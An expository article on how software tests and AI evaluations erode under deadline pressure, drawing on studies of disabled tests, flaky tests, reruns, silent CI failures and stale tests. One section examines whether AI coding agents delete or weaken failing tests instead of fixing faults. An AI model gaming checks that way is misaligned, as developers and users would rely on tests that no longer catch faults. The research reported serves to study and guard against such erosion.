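# How Safety Tests Erode Under Delivery Pressure in Software and AI Organizations

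## Why tests are exposed when a release is late

Companies that make software or train AI models test their products before release. The tests are meant to catch faults that would harm people and, if necessary, to delay the release. They also take time, so an organization that is behind schedule can often catch up a little by cutting back on testing. Researchers have studied this mostly in software teams, and under other names in hospitals, operating theatres and aviation.

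In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a team that runs an online shop's payment software has promised a new version by five o'clock. At two, a check fails because, under some conditions, a customer can get a refund larger than the original payment. The team can find and fix the fault, which may take an hour or three days. It can also switch the check off, rerun it until it passes, or have someone with enough authority decide that oversized refunds are rare and accept the failure for now. Only fixing the fault makes the product safer, but the other options get the release out by five, and probably nothing bad will happen that evening.

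A test suite is the set of checks that an organization runs on a product before changing or releasing it. Many software teams run theirs automatically each time somebody changes the code, which is called continuous integration (CI). Each automated run, called a build, compiles the code and runs the tests, then passes or fails. Teams often make a passing build a condition of release, known as a release gate. If the payment team switches off its refund check, the gate stays in place and the next build passes it without that check.

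The AI counterpart of a software test is the pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release or wide use. A software test compares a result with the expected one and then passes or fails, while an evaluation usually yields a score or a judgment. A model might correctly answer 62 percent of a set of expert questions about viruses, or complete 3 of 20 simulated break-ins to a computer network, or a panel of specialists might conclude that it would give a novice "some" help. Somebody still has to decide what result would be too high and whether the questions represent the real danger. Deciding that a result is acceptable is an exception in the refund case but a routine part of work on an AI model, so a hurried developer can judge the result more leniently without switching off any test.

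### Costs now, benefits that nobody sees

Delivery pressure means deadlines, competition or workload that make it harder to spare time for testing. When testing delays a release by three days, everyone can see that the release missed its date and annoyed a customer, but nobody can see the accident that testing prevented. If a team skips a check and no accident follows, it can't tell afterwards whether the check was unnecessary or the team was lucky.

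For *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* (2026), Martinez Montes, Rajendran and colleagues interviewed 16 testers in Sweden, in industries from aviation to banking. They concluded that testers' successes are invisible, while colleagues attribute failures to them. One interviewee complained of "people changing all the files just before release". Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but testing professionals in *Testing Is Not Boring* (2025) made the same complaint about time, saying that when programming runs late, the time for testing shrinks.

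Testing is exposed largely because it is the last phase before release, so every earlier delay reduces the time left for it (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019). *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, their systematic review of 102 papers, adds that hurried coding may also contribute. Code written in a hurry tends to have more faults, so the need for testing can grow while the time for it shrinks. Postponing internal deadlines does not help if the final deadline stays the same; one product development project in the review came under more pressure that way.

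Testers may also have less power to resist than they once had. In older, phased projects, a release had to pass a formal test phase, which gave testers the standing to delay it. In teams that deliver in short cycles, everyone shares responsibility for quality, and developers write and own tests. Martinez Montes and colleagues argue that a tester's influence then rests mostly on personal relations, though this is a premise of their study, not a finding. An automated build can do some of what the formal test phase did, but where developers own the tests, the people who are late can also change the tests that would block the release.

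The benefit of testing usually becomes visible only when something goes wrong. *An instrument to measure factors that constitute the socio-technical context of testing* (2025) describes a 2024 software bug that coincided with a fault in a testing system, grounded flights around the world and disrupted hospitals. The paper also cautions against treating the choice not to test as pure calculation, comparing it to going without a helmet in the Netherlands, where custom matters as well as risk. It uses this comparison to argue for a survey that the researchers had not yet run.

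### What counts as erosion

A test suite erodes when it loses some of its power to detect danger or stop a release and nobody has justified the loss on safety grounds. Teams often delete tests for good reasons. A shop that stops taking cheques can delete its cheque tests, which is pruning. Deleting the refund test because it is blocking a five o'clock release is erosion, even if no customer ever finds a fault in refunds.

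A test that takes forty minutes to run and has caught nothing in two years is a harder case. Removing it may be sensible, but a good test for a rare accident would have the same record. Anyone proposing to remove it therefore has to explain what danger it covers and whether anything else now covers that danger.

A suite can weaken in five ways:

- Nobody runs the check. The team has disabled it, or skipped it this once.
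- The check runs but no longer checks. Somebody has edited the refund test so that it passes whatever the software does.
- People ignore the failure. Rerunning until the build passes belongs here, and it comes easily to teams with many flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code.
- Somebody records a check that nobody carried out.
- The organization lowers the standard. A refund five percent too large now counts as a pass, and next year's team may take that as the normal level.

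Researchers studying time pressure have mostly documented skipped checks. Kuutila and colleagues cite a survey of 226 software practitioners in which 75 percent named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, making it the most common answer. In another study from their review, aggressive delivery dates led teams to omit quality assurance in six of eight failed projects.

In a milder example, the web browser Firefox's move to rapid releases forced the project to hire extra testers and cut back regression testing, which checks that old features still work, according to *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014). *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which the number of "showstoppers" rose after the change, although the number of bugs did not.

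### What the research on time pressure has measured

The 2019 review by Kuutila and colleagues is the broadest account of time pressure, which researchers define in different ways. Some define it as a perception that time is scarce for what the task demands, and others as how far a project's schedule has been compressed. One team measured this compression by subtracting the duration agreed with the customer from the estimated duration and dividing by the estimate, so a ten-month job sold as an eight-month job scores 0.2. Many researchers also expect an inverted U, in which some pressure improves performance and more of it does harm. Some distinguish pressure that people find stimulating from pressure that they find impossible to meet.

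For their main comparison the reviewers kept studies that had measured outcomes, in company data or in experiments, and left out questionnaires. Seven papers found that pressure made work more efficient, two found the inverted U and two found a loss. On quality, nine papers found that pressure lowered it and three found the opposite. One of the larger effects comes from distributed software projects, where the expected number of defects was 47.1 percent higher at the top of the pressure scale than at the bottom. (The scale measured how unevenly the work fell across the months, which is only a stand-in for pressure.)

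The count on quality is weaker evidence than it appears. The reviewers sorted results by direction and set no threshold for statistical significance, reasonably arguing that many results that just miss significance are still evidence if they point the same way. But this means the nine papers include a study of 31 company projects with a p-value of 0.4, a result that chance could easily produce. The three papers on the other side are also among the nine, because each measured more than one thing.

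Two experiments on testing itself give a better sense of how large the effect of time pressure is. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students test software by hand. Some had a fixed two-hour slot, and others took as long as they needed, averaging 9.87 hours. Mäntylä and colleagues later had 54 students review a requirements document for defects and write test cases from it. To create time pressure, they multiplied each student's points by a factor that fell every minute, from 1.8 for finishing in five minutes to 0.2 for finishing in eighty-five.

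| Experiment and measure | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Itkonen: defects found per tester | 11.28 | 7.58 |
| Mäntylä and Itkonen: defects found per hour | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Mäntylä and colleagues: defects found per student | 4.77 | 4.32 |
| Mäntylä and colleagues: defects found per hour | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Mäntylä and colleagues: test case score | 23.50 | 23.61 |

In the manual testing experiment, a hurried tester found a third fewer defects than an unhurried one, but more than three times as many per hour. Part of that hourly gain may arise because people find the easy defects early, so the first two hours of any session should yield more than the last two. The two groups also worked in unequal settings, according to the later paper. Five hurried testers, working ten hours in total, found 71 percent more defects than one unhurried tester. This is a good argument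 for adding testers, but not for cutting hours while keeping the same number of people.

The later experiment found no statistically significant drop in total defects found and practically no difference in the test cases, though students who spent more time found more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues infer that people under pressure find fewer defects because they have less time, not because they become worse at the task. They recommend moderate pressure, for limited periods, on well-structured work. But in an experiment on writing database queries, also in the review, people under time pressure got no faster and produced fewer correct queries.

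These results are a limited guide to release decisions. The testing experiments used students on small tasks, with only course credit at stake, and studies that find no effect may go unpublished. Laboratory sessions are also too short to show rework or exhaustion. This may be why most simulation models in the review assume that a compressed schedule increases total effort, while most of the measured studies found the work more efficient. Nearly all of the research counts defects, either in the product or found by the tester, and it seldom examines whether the test suite itself was weaker afterwards.

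*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that question. Testers tend to write tests that confirm the specification (a valid refund goes through) and too few that try to violate it (a refund for twice the price). Time pressure did not notably strengthen this tendency in the original experiment, with 42 graduate students, but it did when the researchers pooled those results with three replications. A suite written in a hurry may therefore be full of passing tests and still miss the dangerous cases. The Swedish testers similarly said that when requirements changed late, they kept to the "must-pass" tests and put off the unusual cases.

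Newer evidence from working projects is mixed. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) followed eight open-source projects through 371 releases and measured code debt, the estimated time needed to clean up poorly written code. Debt tended to build up as release dates approached in Home Assistant, GitLab, Kubernetes and Ansible, but showed no clear pattern in Django, Jenkins, Eclipse and Go. The paper attributes the difference partly to maturity, since the unaffected projects are older. Those projects also have fewer contributors, however, and eight projects are too few to separate the effect of age from that of contributor numbers. The paper claims no causal link, and code debt is at best related to test quality.

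*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) complicates the simple story that more pressure leads to more shortcuts. It tests a model by Robert Austin in which two developers report to a manager who cannot see shortcuts, such as a check quietly switched off. Each developer gets an unrealistic deadline with probability *p*. Admitting a delay carries a career penalty *C*, but only if the colleague appears to be on time. A shortcut avoids that penalty but harms both developers by a smaller amount, *Q*, by damaging the company's name. If the colleague is honest about delays, he appears on time only when his own deadline is realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*. The average penalty for admitting a delay is then (1 − *p*)*C*, and honesty is at least as good as a shortcut once this falls to *Q* or below. With the experiment's values, *C* = 4 and *Q* = 2,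 this happens when at least half of all deadlines are unrealistic, because lateness is then common enough to carry little shame.

Students behaved somewhat as the model predicts. In an abstract version of the game, 25 percent of those facing an unrealistic deadline chose quality over a shortcut when *p* was 0.4, and 79 percent did when *p* was 0.9. With real programming tasks, the shares were 43 and 60 percent. Basten and colleagues take this as support for the idea that constant pressure can protect quality. But the total number of shortcuts in the programming tasks rose with pressure, from 92 in 352 deadlines at the lower level to 127 in 352 at the higher one, which is worse for anyone who has to use the product. Each unrealistic deadline was less likely to produce a shortcut, but there were so many more of them that the total still increased. Basten and colleagues concede that such a high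 rate of unrealistic deadlines might be unworkable, and suggest changing the penalties instead. In the model, as the penalty for admitting a delay comes down towards *Q*, the level of pressure needed for honesty falls towards zero, so unrealistic deadlines become unnecessary.

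## Tests that are switched off, left failing or pass without checking

In the model that Basten and colleagues tested, the manager cannot see shortcuts. Real software projects are easier to inspect because teams keep every past version of their code and tests, so anyone with access can look up when a test stopped running. Researchers have used these histories to count disabled tests, and automated build logs to measure how long teams leave failures unfixed.

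In Java, a common programming language, the payment team's refund test might look like this with the testing tool JUnit:

```java
@Test
public void refundCannotExceedPrice() {
    Order order = new Order(40.00);
    assertFalse(order.acceptsRefund(80.00));
}
```

The `@Test` mark makes JUnit run the method below it. The line that starts with `assertFalse` is an assertion, the part that does the checking. If the shop accepts a refund of 80 on an order of 40, the assertion fails, and so does the build. A developer in a hurry can disable the test by adding one line:

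```java
@Ignore("look at this after the release")
@Test
public void refundCannotExceedPrice() { ... }
```

The developer can also put slashes in front of every line, which turns the method into a comment that the computer skips. Deleting the `@Test` mark works too, and TestNG, another testing tool, has a setting for disabling tests. The build passes in every case, but colleagues are more likely to notice `@Ignore`, because JUnit reports how many tests it ignored, while a commented-out test doesn't appear in the report.

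### What happened to 3,017 disabled tests

In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) searched for all of these methods in 15 open-source Java systems, including the data-processing tools Hadoop, Kafka and Flink. In 122,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from January 2015 to January 2020, they found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or a whole class of tests. That is 19 percent more than the number of routine tidying changes, such as renamings, in the same test code. Developers tend to disable tests in batches, though, so the disabling changes appeared in fewer commits (949) than the tidying changes did (1,334).

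The researchers then followed 3,017 disabled tests to see what became of them.

| Outcome by January 2020 | Tests | Share | Median time disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still disabled | 1,251 | 41% | about 793 days |
| Running again | 918 | 30% | about 39 days |
| Deleted | 848 | 28% | about 92 days |

The times appear to be medians of averages, probably one average per system, so individual tests will have varied much more. Some of the 1,251 tests may have been re-enabled after the study ended, but that can't be true of many, because the tests that were re-enabled during the study had typically been off for about six weeks, and these had typically been off for more than two years.

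When developers switched a test back on, they left it unchanged in 58 percent of cases, which suggests that the test had often been sound. It is harder to tell whether the deleted tests were still useful. Kim and colleagues think that many had become obsolete, in which case deleting them was routine cleanup. But a test that has been off for three months no longer blocks anything, so developers have little reason to check what it protected before they delete it.

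To find out why developers disable tests, two of the researchers read the commit messages, comments and bug reports for a sample of cases. They classified 327 tests.

| Reason for disabling the test | Tests | Came back |
|---|---|---|
| The test was failing | 133 | about 31% |
| A new or changed feature was unfinished | 62 | 30 |
| Developers were retiring a feature or reorganizing code | 16 | not given |
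| The test needed manual set-up, was costly to run or was experimental | 38 | not given |
| Outside software that the system relied on caused trouble | 21 | 6 |
| The test was redundant, or inherited and not needed | 16 | not given |
| The test was obsolete | 5 | not given |
| The developer disabled it by mistake | 4 | 4 |
| No reason found | 32 | 7 |

The 133 failing tests include 42 flaky ones, which developers distrust because they often fail when there is no real fault. Developers switched only 7 of the 42 back on. Another 7 tests failed because of bugs that the developers had decided not to fix, and none of those were switched back on.

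Some of these reasons are legitimate. Disabling a duplicate or obsolete test is reasonable, but only 21 of the 327 cases clearly fit that description. Switching off a test for a half-built feature is also reasonable if someone switches it back on when the feature is finished, which happened in about half the cases. Tests set aside for manual running also depend on someone remembering them. Flink has a comment instructing developers to run certain speed tests by hand before each release, but Kim and colleagues could not tell whether anyone does.

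Tests seem to stay off more often because developers forget them than because the bugs are hard to fix. Of 141 sampled tests that were still off, developers had fixed the issue behind 68 percent but left the tests off. Only 10 percent had an unresolved issue in the project's tracker, the shared list of bugs and tasks, and 22 percent had no entry there.

Kim and colleagues suggest that developers disable tests to meet deadlines, but they did not record deadlines, so they cannot say how often that was the motive. They also did not measure whether faults went undetected because a test was disabled. They left out tests that were only partly disabled, such as by commenting out one assertion, which would be a less conspicuous way to get a build to pass.

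### Failures left standing

A team can also leave a failing test switched on and work around it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, projects use GitHub Actions to run builds and other automated jobs in sequences called workflows. Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Red?*, analysed 30.9 million workflow runs from 43,936 public projects between February and September 2026. They grouped the failures into streaks, each beginning when a previously passing workflow fails and ending when it next passes.

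One run in ten failed, and three-quarters of the failing runs directly followed another failure of the same workflow. Most streaks of failures were short, with a median of 1.9 hours. But the 19.5 percent that lasted more than a day made up 91.7 percent of the total time workflows spent failing, and the 4.5 percent that lasted more than a week made up 67.7 percent. A team can therefore fix nearly every failure the same day and still have a failing build most of the time because it leaves one failure unfixed.

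A standing failure can hide later ones. If a refund test is already failing, a new fault in the tax calculation does not change the build's result, so someone would have to read the details to notice it. The code often keeps changing in the meantime. Of the streaks with several failing runs, 62.7 percent received new commits before they ended. Among scheduled workflows that had been failing for more than a week, the figure was 74.4 percent, so most of these projects were not abandoned. Their developers may not have known about the failures, because GitHub notifies only the person who last edited the schedule, and only if that person has asked for notifications.

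Some streaks have causes other than neglect. About a third (33.8 percent) began without any change to the project's files, and 41.8 percent ended without one, so the same code had both passed and failed. When Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues read the logs of 100 streaks, they traced 22 to network trouble or an outside service and 21 to failing tests. Fourteen of those 21 failures began or ended without any change to the code, which suggests flaky tests. Rerunning is a sensible first response to such failures, but it rarely works after repeated failures. The next run on the same code passed in 57.7 percent of cases after one failure, but in only 3.5 percent after six or more.

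These figures cover automated jobs of all kinds. Only 43 percent of the workflows ran tests, and some just sorted incoming bug reports. The data also do not show whether a project released its software during a streak.

*Test Alert Snooze* (2026, summarized by Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues) is a smaller study of tests alone, in which Shirakawa and colleagues searched 27 projects for tests that kept failing through several commits in a row. Only four projects had such tests, but those cases accounted for 42.9 percent of all test failures in the study, and the commits made while the tests were failing were rarely bug fixes. Tolerating a failing test looks like a habit of particular teams, although 27 projects is a small sample.

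Developers have complained for years about teams that run the tools of continuous integration without following its practices, and *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) takes its title from their name for such teams. Among 1,270 open-source projects, 85 percent had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days. That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because of how the limit was set. The researchers knew of no accepted limit, so they chose four days because three-quarters of the broken builds in their data were fixed within that time. About a quarter of all broken builds therefore had to count as slow, and a project with hundreds of builds needed only one of them to be counted in the 85 percent. The data also end in 2016. A more useful result is that large projects fixed their broken builds in one or two days on average, while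 very small ones took about twenty.

### Passes that check nothing

A failing build is at least visible to anyone who looks. A test that passes without checking anything is harder to find, and it can come about by accident. Suppose the payment team writes a test that goes through one day's refunds:

```java
for (Refund refund : shop.refundsOn(testDay)) {
    assertTrue(refund.amount() <= refund.price());
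}
```

If the test data contain no refunds for that day, the assertion inside the loop never runs, and the test passes whatever the shop's software does.

Programmers call a passing test a rotten green test if it contains an assertion that never runs. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, built a tool that records which lines of a test execute, and ran it on 67 popular Java projects. They found 427 rotten tests in 26 of them. In 253 cases, the assertion was inside a condition that was never true. In a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, the assertion was inside a loop that had nothing to loop over. In Flink, a guard clause meant for special cases always made a test stop before its first assertion.

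Of the 427 tests, 111 are in a single project. Sixteen are more a matter of style, because the developer wrote an assertion that must fail instead of a plain "fail" command. Martinez and colleagues do not give the total number of tests, so nobody can work out a rate. The examples look like honest mistakes, and nothing in the study connects them with deadlines, but they still give a team false confidence that a test is checking its refunds.

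An assertion may also run but check too little. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) removed the entire contents of a piece of a program that the tests ran, then ran the tests again. If every test still passed, no test had been checking what that piece did. They found such pieces in all 21 projects they examined. However, when they reviewed 101 of them with the developers, the developers thought only 30 were worth testing better. Many gaps in a test suite evidently involve code whose failure would matter little, though developers who would have to write the extra tests are not neutral judges of that.

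#### Jobs that report success without doing their work

The error can also be in the system that runs the tests. When a program ends, it returns an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. A CI system uses this code to decide whether a job passed. Suppose a job's script runs the tests and then uploads a report. Unless the developer has set the script to stop at the first error, it returns the exit code of its last command, so the job passes if the upload succeeds, even when the tests fail.

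Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Illusion of Success*, studied such silent failures at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. They also read 92 public reports of silent failures from users of GitLab, the system TELUS uses. The most common causes were files that a job failed to store or fetch (26 reports), faults in the temporary storage that jobs share (21) and ignored exit codes (17). Seven reports described jobs that skipped some or all of their script, and three concerned test failures that the system ignored.

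Silent failures leave little or nothing in the logs, so Aïdasso and colleagues counted reruns instead of counting the failures directly. Across 81 projects and 142,387 jobs, developers reran 11 percent of the jobs marked successful without changing any code. The median delay before these reruns was 6.9 hours, compared with 11.4 minutes for jobs that had openly failed. The researchers infer that developers often discovered much later that a "successful" job had not done its work. The odds of a rerun were 89 percent higher for testing jobs than for jobs that release or install software.

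A rerun is only indirect evidence of a silent failure, because developers may repeat a successful job for other reasons, such as reinstalling a program after someone has cleaned up the server. TELUS engineers told Aïdasso and colleagues that they rerun successful jobs because of silent failures, and the researchers expect other reasons to be rare. But the strongest predictor in their statistical model was how often the same developer had recently rerun other jobs. This could mean that the developer was working on an unreliable part of the system, or that some developers rerun jobs out of habit. The count also misses silent failures that nobody noticed. The true rate of silent failures at TELUS could therefore be higher or lower than 11 percent.

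### Old tests that rarely fail

Feldt (2013), in *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?*, followed 1,620 tests of one large system at the telecommunications company Ericsson through more than half a million runs over two and a half years. Teams retired only 6.4 percent of the tests in his main set and 1 percent in a second set, and they ran older tests more often than new ones.

Tests failed less often as they aged. In the main set, tests failed in 11.0 percent of runs in their first year, 4.7 percent in the second, 1.3 percent in the third and 0.3 percent in the fourth. The second set started lower, at 4.1 percent, and fell to 0.1 percent. Feldt estimates that the failure rate halves in between five months and a year.

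The decline matters when deciding whether to remove a test that seldom catches anything, and it has at least two possible explanations. Developers may have fixed the faults the test could find and learned not to reintroduce them, in which case the test still guards against their return. Or the product may have changed so much that the test now checks something that no longer matters. Feldt had only dates and results, so he could not tell which explanation was right. A team can find out for a single test by planting a fault the test should catch and seeing whether the test fails, much as Vera-Pérez and colleagues did. Feldt's findings come from one system, and he had to estimate a test's age from its first recorded run.

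### Coding agents and the temptation to delete a test

AI coding agents now do much of this work. An agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until it judges the task complete. It could end this loop by deleting the failing test instead of fixing the fault, so developers may reasonably fear that agents will do that.

The largest comparison so far gives little support to that fear. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) collected 114,134 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's developers review before merging) from 391 Java projects, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They found traces of an agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Copilot in 18,375 requests and treated the rest as human work. They compared the two groups within each project and allowed for the size of the change.

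Requests involving an agent added tests more often, with odds 1.50 to 1.58 times those of human requests, depending on the kind of change. They deleted tests less often, with odds 0.51 to 0.77 times those of human requests. If people deleted a test in 10 percent of their requests, requests involving an agent would do so in about 5 to 8 percent. Deleting a test is not necessarily a sign of cheating. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs in which, when tests began to fail, developers deleted them more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

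However, the study covers only merged changes, so if an agent deleted an awkward test and the reviewer rejected the request, the deletion is not in the data. The study also compared the code only before and after each merge, so it would miss a test that an agent deleted and a developer restored before the merge. Weakening an assertion counts as modifying a test, not deleting one, although agents also modified tests less often (0.70 to 0.76 times the odds). People took part in the agent-supported requests, and some of the "human" requests may have involved an undetected agent. The study therefore shows what projects accept from agents working with people, not what an agent would do alone.

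The results in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) are less reassuring. The sample of 4,882 agent requests in Java and Python includes some that projects did not merge. Of the requests that changed the product's code, 50.4 percent changed no tests. In Java requests that changed tests without testing any more of the agent's new code, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. These counts exclude requests whose new code was already fully covered by existing tests. The net loss is worrying, but it comes from a few dozen requests at most, so one or two large clean-ups could account for it. The study had no human requests for comparison and did not report whether the deleted tests were obsolete.

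A better-supported worry is about tests that agents leave unchanged. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, for updating tests when a program changes. After a change, some tests break, some new behaviour has no test, and some tests go stale, meaning they still pass but no longer check the behaviour that matters. Suppose the online shop starts paying some refunds in vouchers. A test that checks only cash refunds will keep passing even if a customer receives a voucher for twice the price.

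According to Milanese and colleagues' summary of their results, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair broken tests but did worst on stale ones. Their explanation is that errors drive an agent's loop, and a stale test produces no error. This can weaken a test suite even when nobody is cutting corners, and stale tests could build up faster if agents make more of the changes.

*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) counts an updated test as successful only if it passes on the new code and fails on the old, which partly guards against hollow tests. The best agents succeeded in about 74 percent of updating tasks and 77.5 percent of tasks that required new tests. Nearly all of their remaining attempts at new tests were redundant. Their passing tests caught about 57 percent of the faults researchers planted in the code. It is hard to say whether that is poor without a human score on the same tasks.

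### Getting tests back into use

Kim and colleagues recommend that developers open a ticket, an entry in the project's issue tracker, whenever they disable a test. Their own data suggest that this is not enough, because most of the sampled tests that were still off had a ticket that developers closed when they fixed the bug. The ticket would have to stay open until the test runs again. A separate ticket for the test would be better, since fixing the bug would not close it.

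Each disabled test could also have a named owner, but that person may leave the team. GitHub notifies only one person when a scheduled workflow fails, and that person may have left the project years ago. The owner therefore has to be a current team member, and somebody has to reassign the test when the owner leaves. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues suggest that GitHub warn all of a project's active developers once a workflow has been failing for a day.

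The most direct way to keep a disabled test from being forgotten is to give it an expiry date. The developer disables the refund test until the first of next month, for example, and from that day the build fails unless the test is running again or someone has set a new date. This is close to what safety-critical industries call a waiver. For silent failures, Aïdasso and colleagues propose a second job that checks whether the first one worked, for example by confirming that the test report exists.

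None of these studies measured whether such rules work. Kim and colleagues did not try out their tickets, and Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues leave it to a future survey to ask whether a warning after a day would have helped. The case for the rules rests on the finding that most disabled tests stay off after the original problem has gone, so a reminder looks worthwhile. A reminder will do less where the team disabled the test on purpose to meet a deadline. If the expiry falls in the week of a release, the team can extend it, though someone then has to make that decision again under their own name.

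## Unreliable tests and the habit of ignoring failures

In Kim and colleagues' sample, almost a third of the failing tests that developers had switched off were flaky. If a flaky test stays on, it keeps failing when nothing is wrong, so developers get used to rerunning the build without reading the error, and sooner or later they do the same with a real failure. A deadline makes this more tempting, because the release can go ahead if they assume the failure is false.

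### What makes a test flaky

Suppose the payment team's refund test requests a refund and waits two seconds for an answer. On a busy machine the answer takes three seconds, and the test fails although the refund is correct. Another test may be written for an empty order database and fail whenever an earlier test has left an order there, so its result depends on which tests ran before it. A test that contacts a bank's server will fail when the network is down.

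Developers disagree about the most common cause of flaky tests. In the 170 responses collected for *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022), the top cause was tests that don't set up or clean up after themselves properly, followed by network trouble. The 335 developers and testers surveyed for *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) ranked concurrency first, meaning that parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. "Unknown" ranked third in one survey and fourth in the other, so developers often never find out why a test was flaky.

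A fault in the product can also make a test flaky. Suppose a customer clicks the refund button twice in quick succession. Each request checks whether the shop has already refunded the order. If both checks run before the shop records either refund, it pays twice. A test for double refunds will fail only when the two requests arrive close enough together. It will look like any other flaky test, but customers can trigger the same fault.

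Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, and three of them traced some of their test flakiness to the product's own code. Another described some test failures as flaky and, when asked how her team detected them, said they appeared at customers' premises. After a customer complained, she reran the relevant test many times and reproduced a real memory fault.

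### Why small failure rates matter

A build passes only if all of its tests pass, so rare false failures in individual tests can make builds fail often. If each of *N* tests fails falsely with probability *p*, independently of the others, a build of sound code fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,000 tests that each fail falsely once in 2,000 runs (*p* = 0.0005), that probability is 39 percent.

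How informative a failed build is depends on its positive predictive value, the share of failures that point to a real fault. If 5 percent of changes contain a fault and the test suite catches 90 percent of those, then out of 1,000 changes, 50 are faulty and the suite catches 45.

| Out of 1,000 changes | *p* = 0.0005 | *p* = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes whose build fails falsely | 374 | 46 |
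| Faulty changes that the suite catches | 45 | 45 |
| Share of failed builds that signal a fault | about 11% | about 49% |

At the higher rate, a developer who looks into every failed build will find nothing wrong about eight times in nine. The suite catches faults equally well in both columns, but at the higher rate a failed build gives developers less reason to suspect a real fault.

Adding tests makes this worse and can give developers better reason to ignore failures. If the team doubles its suite to 2,000 tests and *p* stays at 0.0005, 63 percent of sound builds fail, and only about 7 percent of failures signal a fault, assuming the suite still catches 90 percent of faults.

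Real rates can be much higher than the one in this example. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, by Lam, Muşlu and colleagues, cites a report from Google that 1.5 percent of all the company's test runs were flaky, thirty times the rate assumed here. When failures are not independent, the formula overstates how many builds fail, since a network outage that makes fifty tests fail at once spoils only one build. Rates also differ between tests. A few bad tests may cause most of the flaky failures, and fixing those would then help a great deal.

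### What reruns hide

Teams usually respond by running the failed test again. In the example, this works very well against false alarms. A test with *p* = 0.0005 fails twice in a row once in four million attempts, so if teams rerun each failed test once, only about one sound build in 4,000 would still fail.

Rerunning a failed test gives a real fault another chance to stay hidden. The web browser project Chromium reruns a failed test up to five times and blocks the build only if all six runs fail. A fault that makes a test fail in half of all runs therefore has a (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, chance of blocking the build.

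| How often the fault shows | Blocked with no rerun | With one rerun | With five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every run | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| In 9 runs out of 10 | 90% | 81% | 53% |
| In half of runs | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| In 1 run out of 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.0001% |

In this example, the first rerun removes nearly all the false alarms, and the other four mainly let intermittent faults through. Extra reruns are more useful when the cause of a false failure persists, such as a server outage that lasts several minutes.

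Later builds can still catch an intermittent fault that gets through, because they run the same test. A fault that blocks 1 build in 64 will take 64 builds on average to block one, which may be only a couple of days on a busy project. But by then the failure will appear next to somebody else's change, and the test will have a record of passing on reruns, so the developer who sees it will have two reasons to think the failure is false.

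### Chromium's flaky tests and the faults they found

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how much a team would lose by dismissing flaky tests. The study used the results of 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds on Linux, covering nine months of 2022 and about 1.8 million test failures. It followed Chromium's own rule, which counts a failure as flaky if the test passes on a rerun and as a sign of a fault if it fails every time. By that rule, fewer than 1 percent of the failures came from faults, and every build had at least one flaky test.

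Researchers have built many programs that predict which tests are flaky, so that developers can disregard those tests. Haben and colleagues trained a common type, which looks at the words in a test's code, on the first 8,000 builds and tried it on the last 2,000. When it labelled a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2 percent of the time. But it also gave that label to 1,768 (76.2 percent) of the 2,320 failures that signalled a fault.

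Both figures can be true because real failures were rare. Flaky failures made up 98.9 percent of the failures in the trial, so a program that labeled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9 percent of the time while missing every fault. A precision of 99.2 percent is only 0.3 percentage points better.

Haben and colleagues then trained the program on individual failures instead of on tests, and in another version added how long the test ran and how often it had recently been flaky. The results show a trade-off. (The last two counts of false alarms follow from the paper's percentages.)

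| Predictor | Real failures dismissed | False alarms left for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the test, trained on tests | 76.2% | 2,435 |
| Words in the test, trained on failures | 20.3% | about 18,900 |
| The same, with running time and history | 42.3% | about 2,800 |

The second version keeps most of the real failures, but developers would have to check about ten false alarms for each real failure. The third is more practical but still discards two in five real failures. Haben and colleagues consider none of them ready for use at Chromium.

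Flaky tests can also find faults, so a better predictor of flaky tests would not solve the problem. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault at some point, 897 (38.3 percent) were flaky in other builds. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds that Chromium's rule blocked, every test that revealed a fault was also flaky at another time. If developers had ignored all tests with any record of flakiness, about three-quarters of the blocked builds would have passed.

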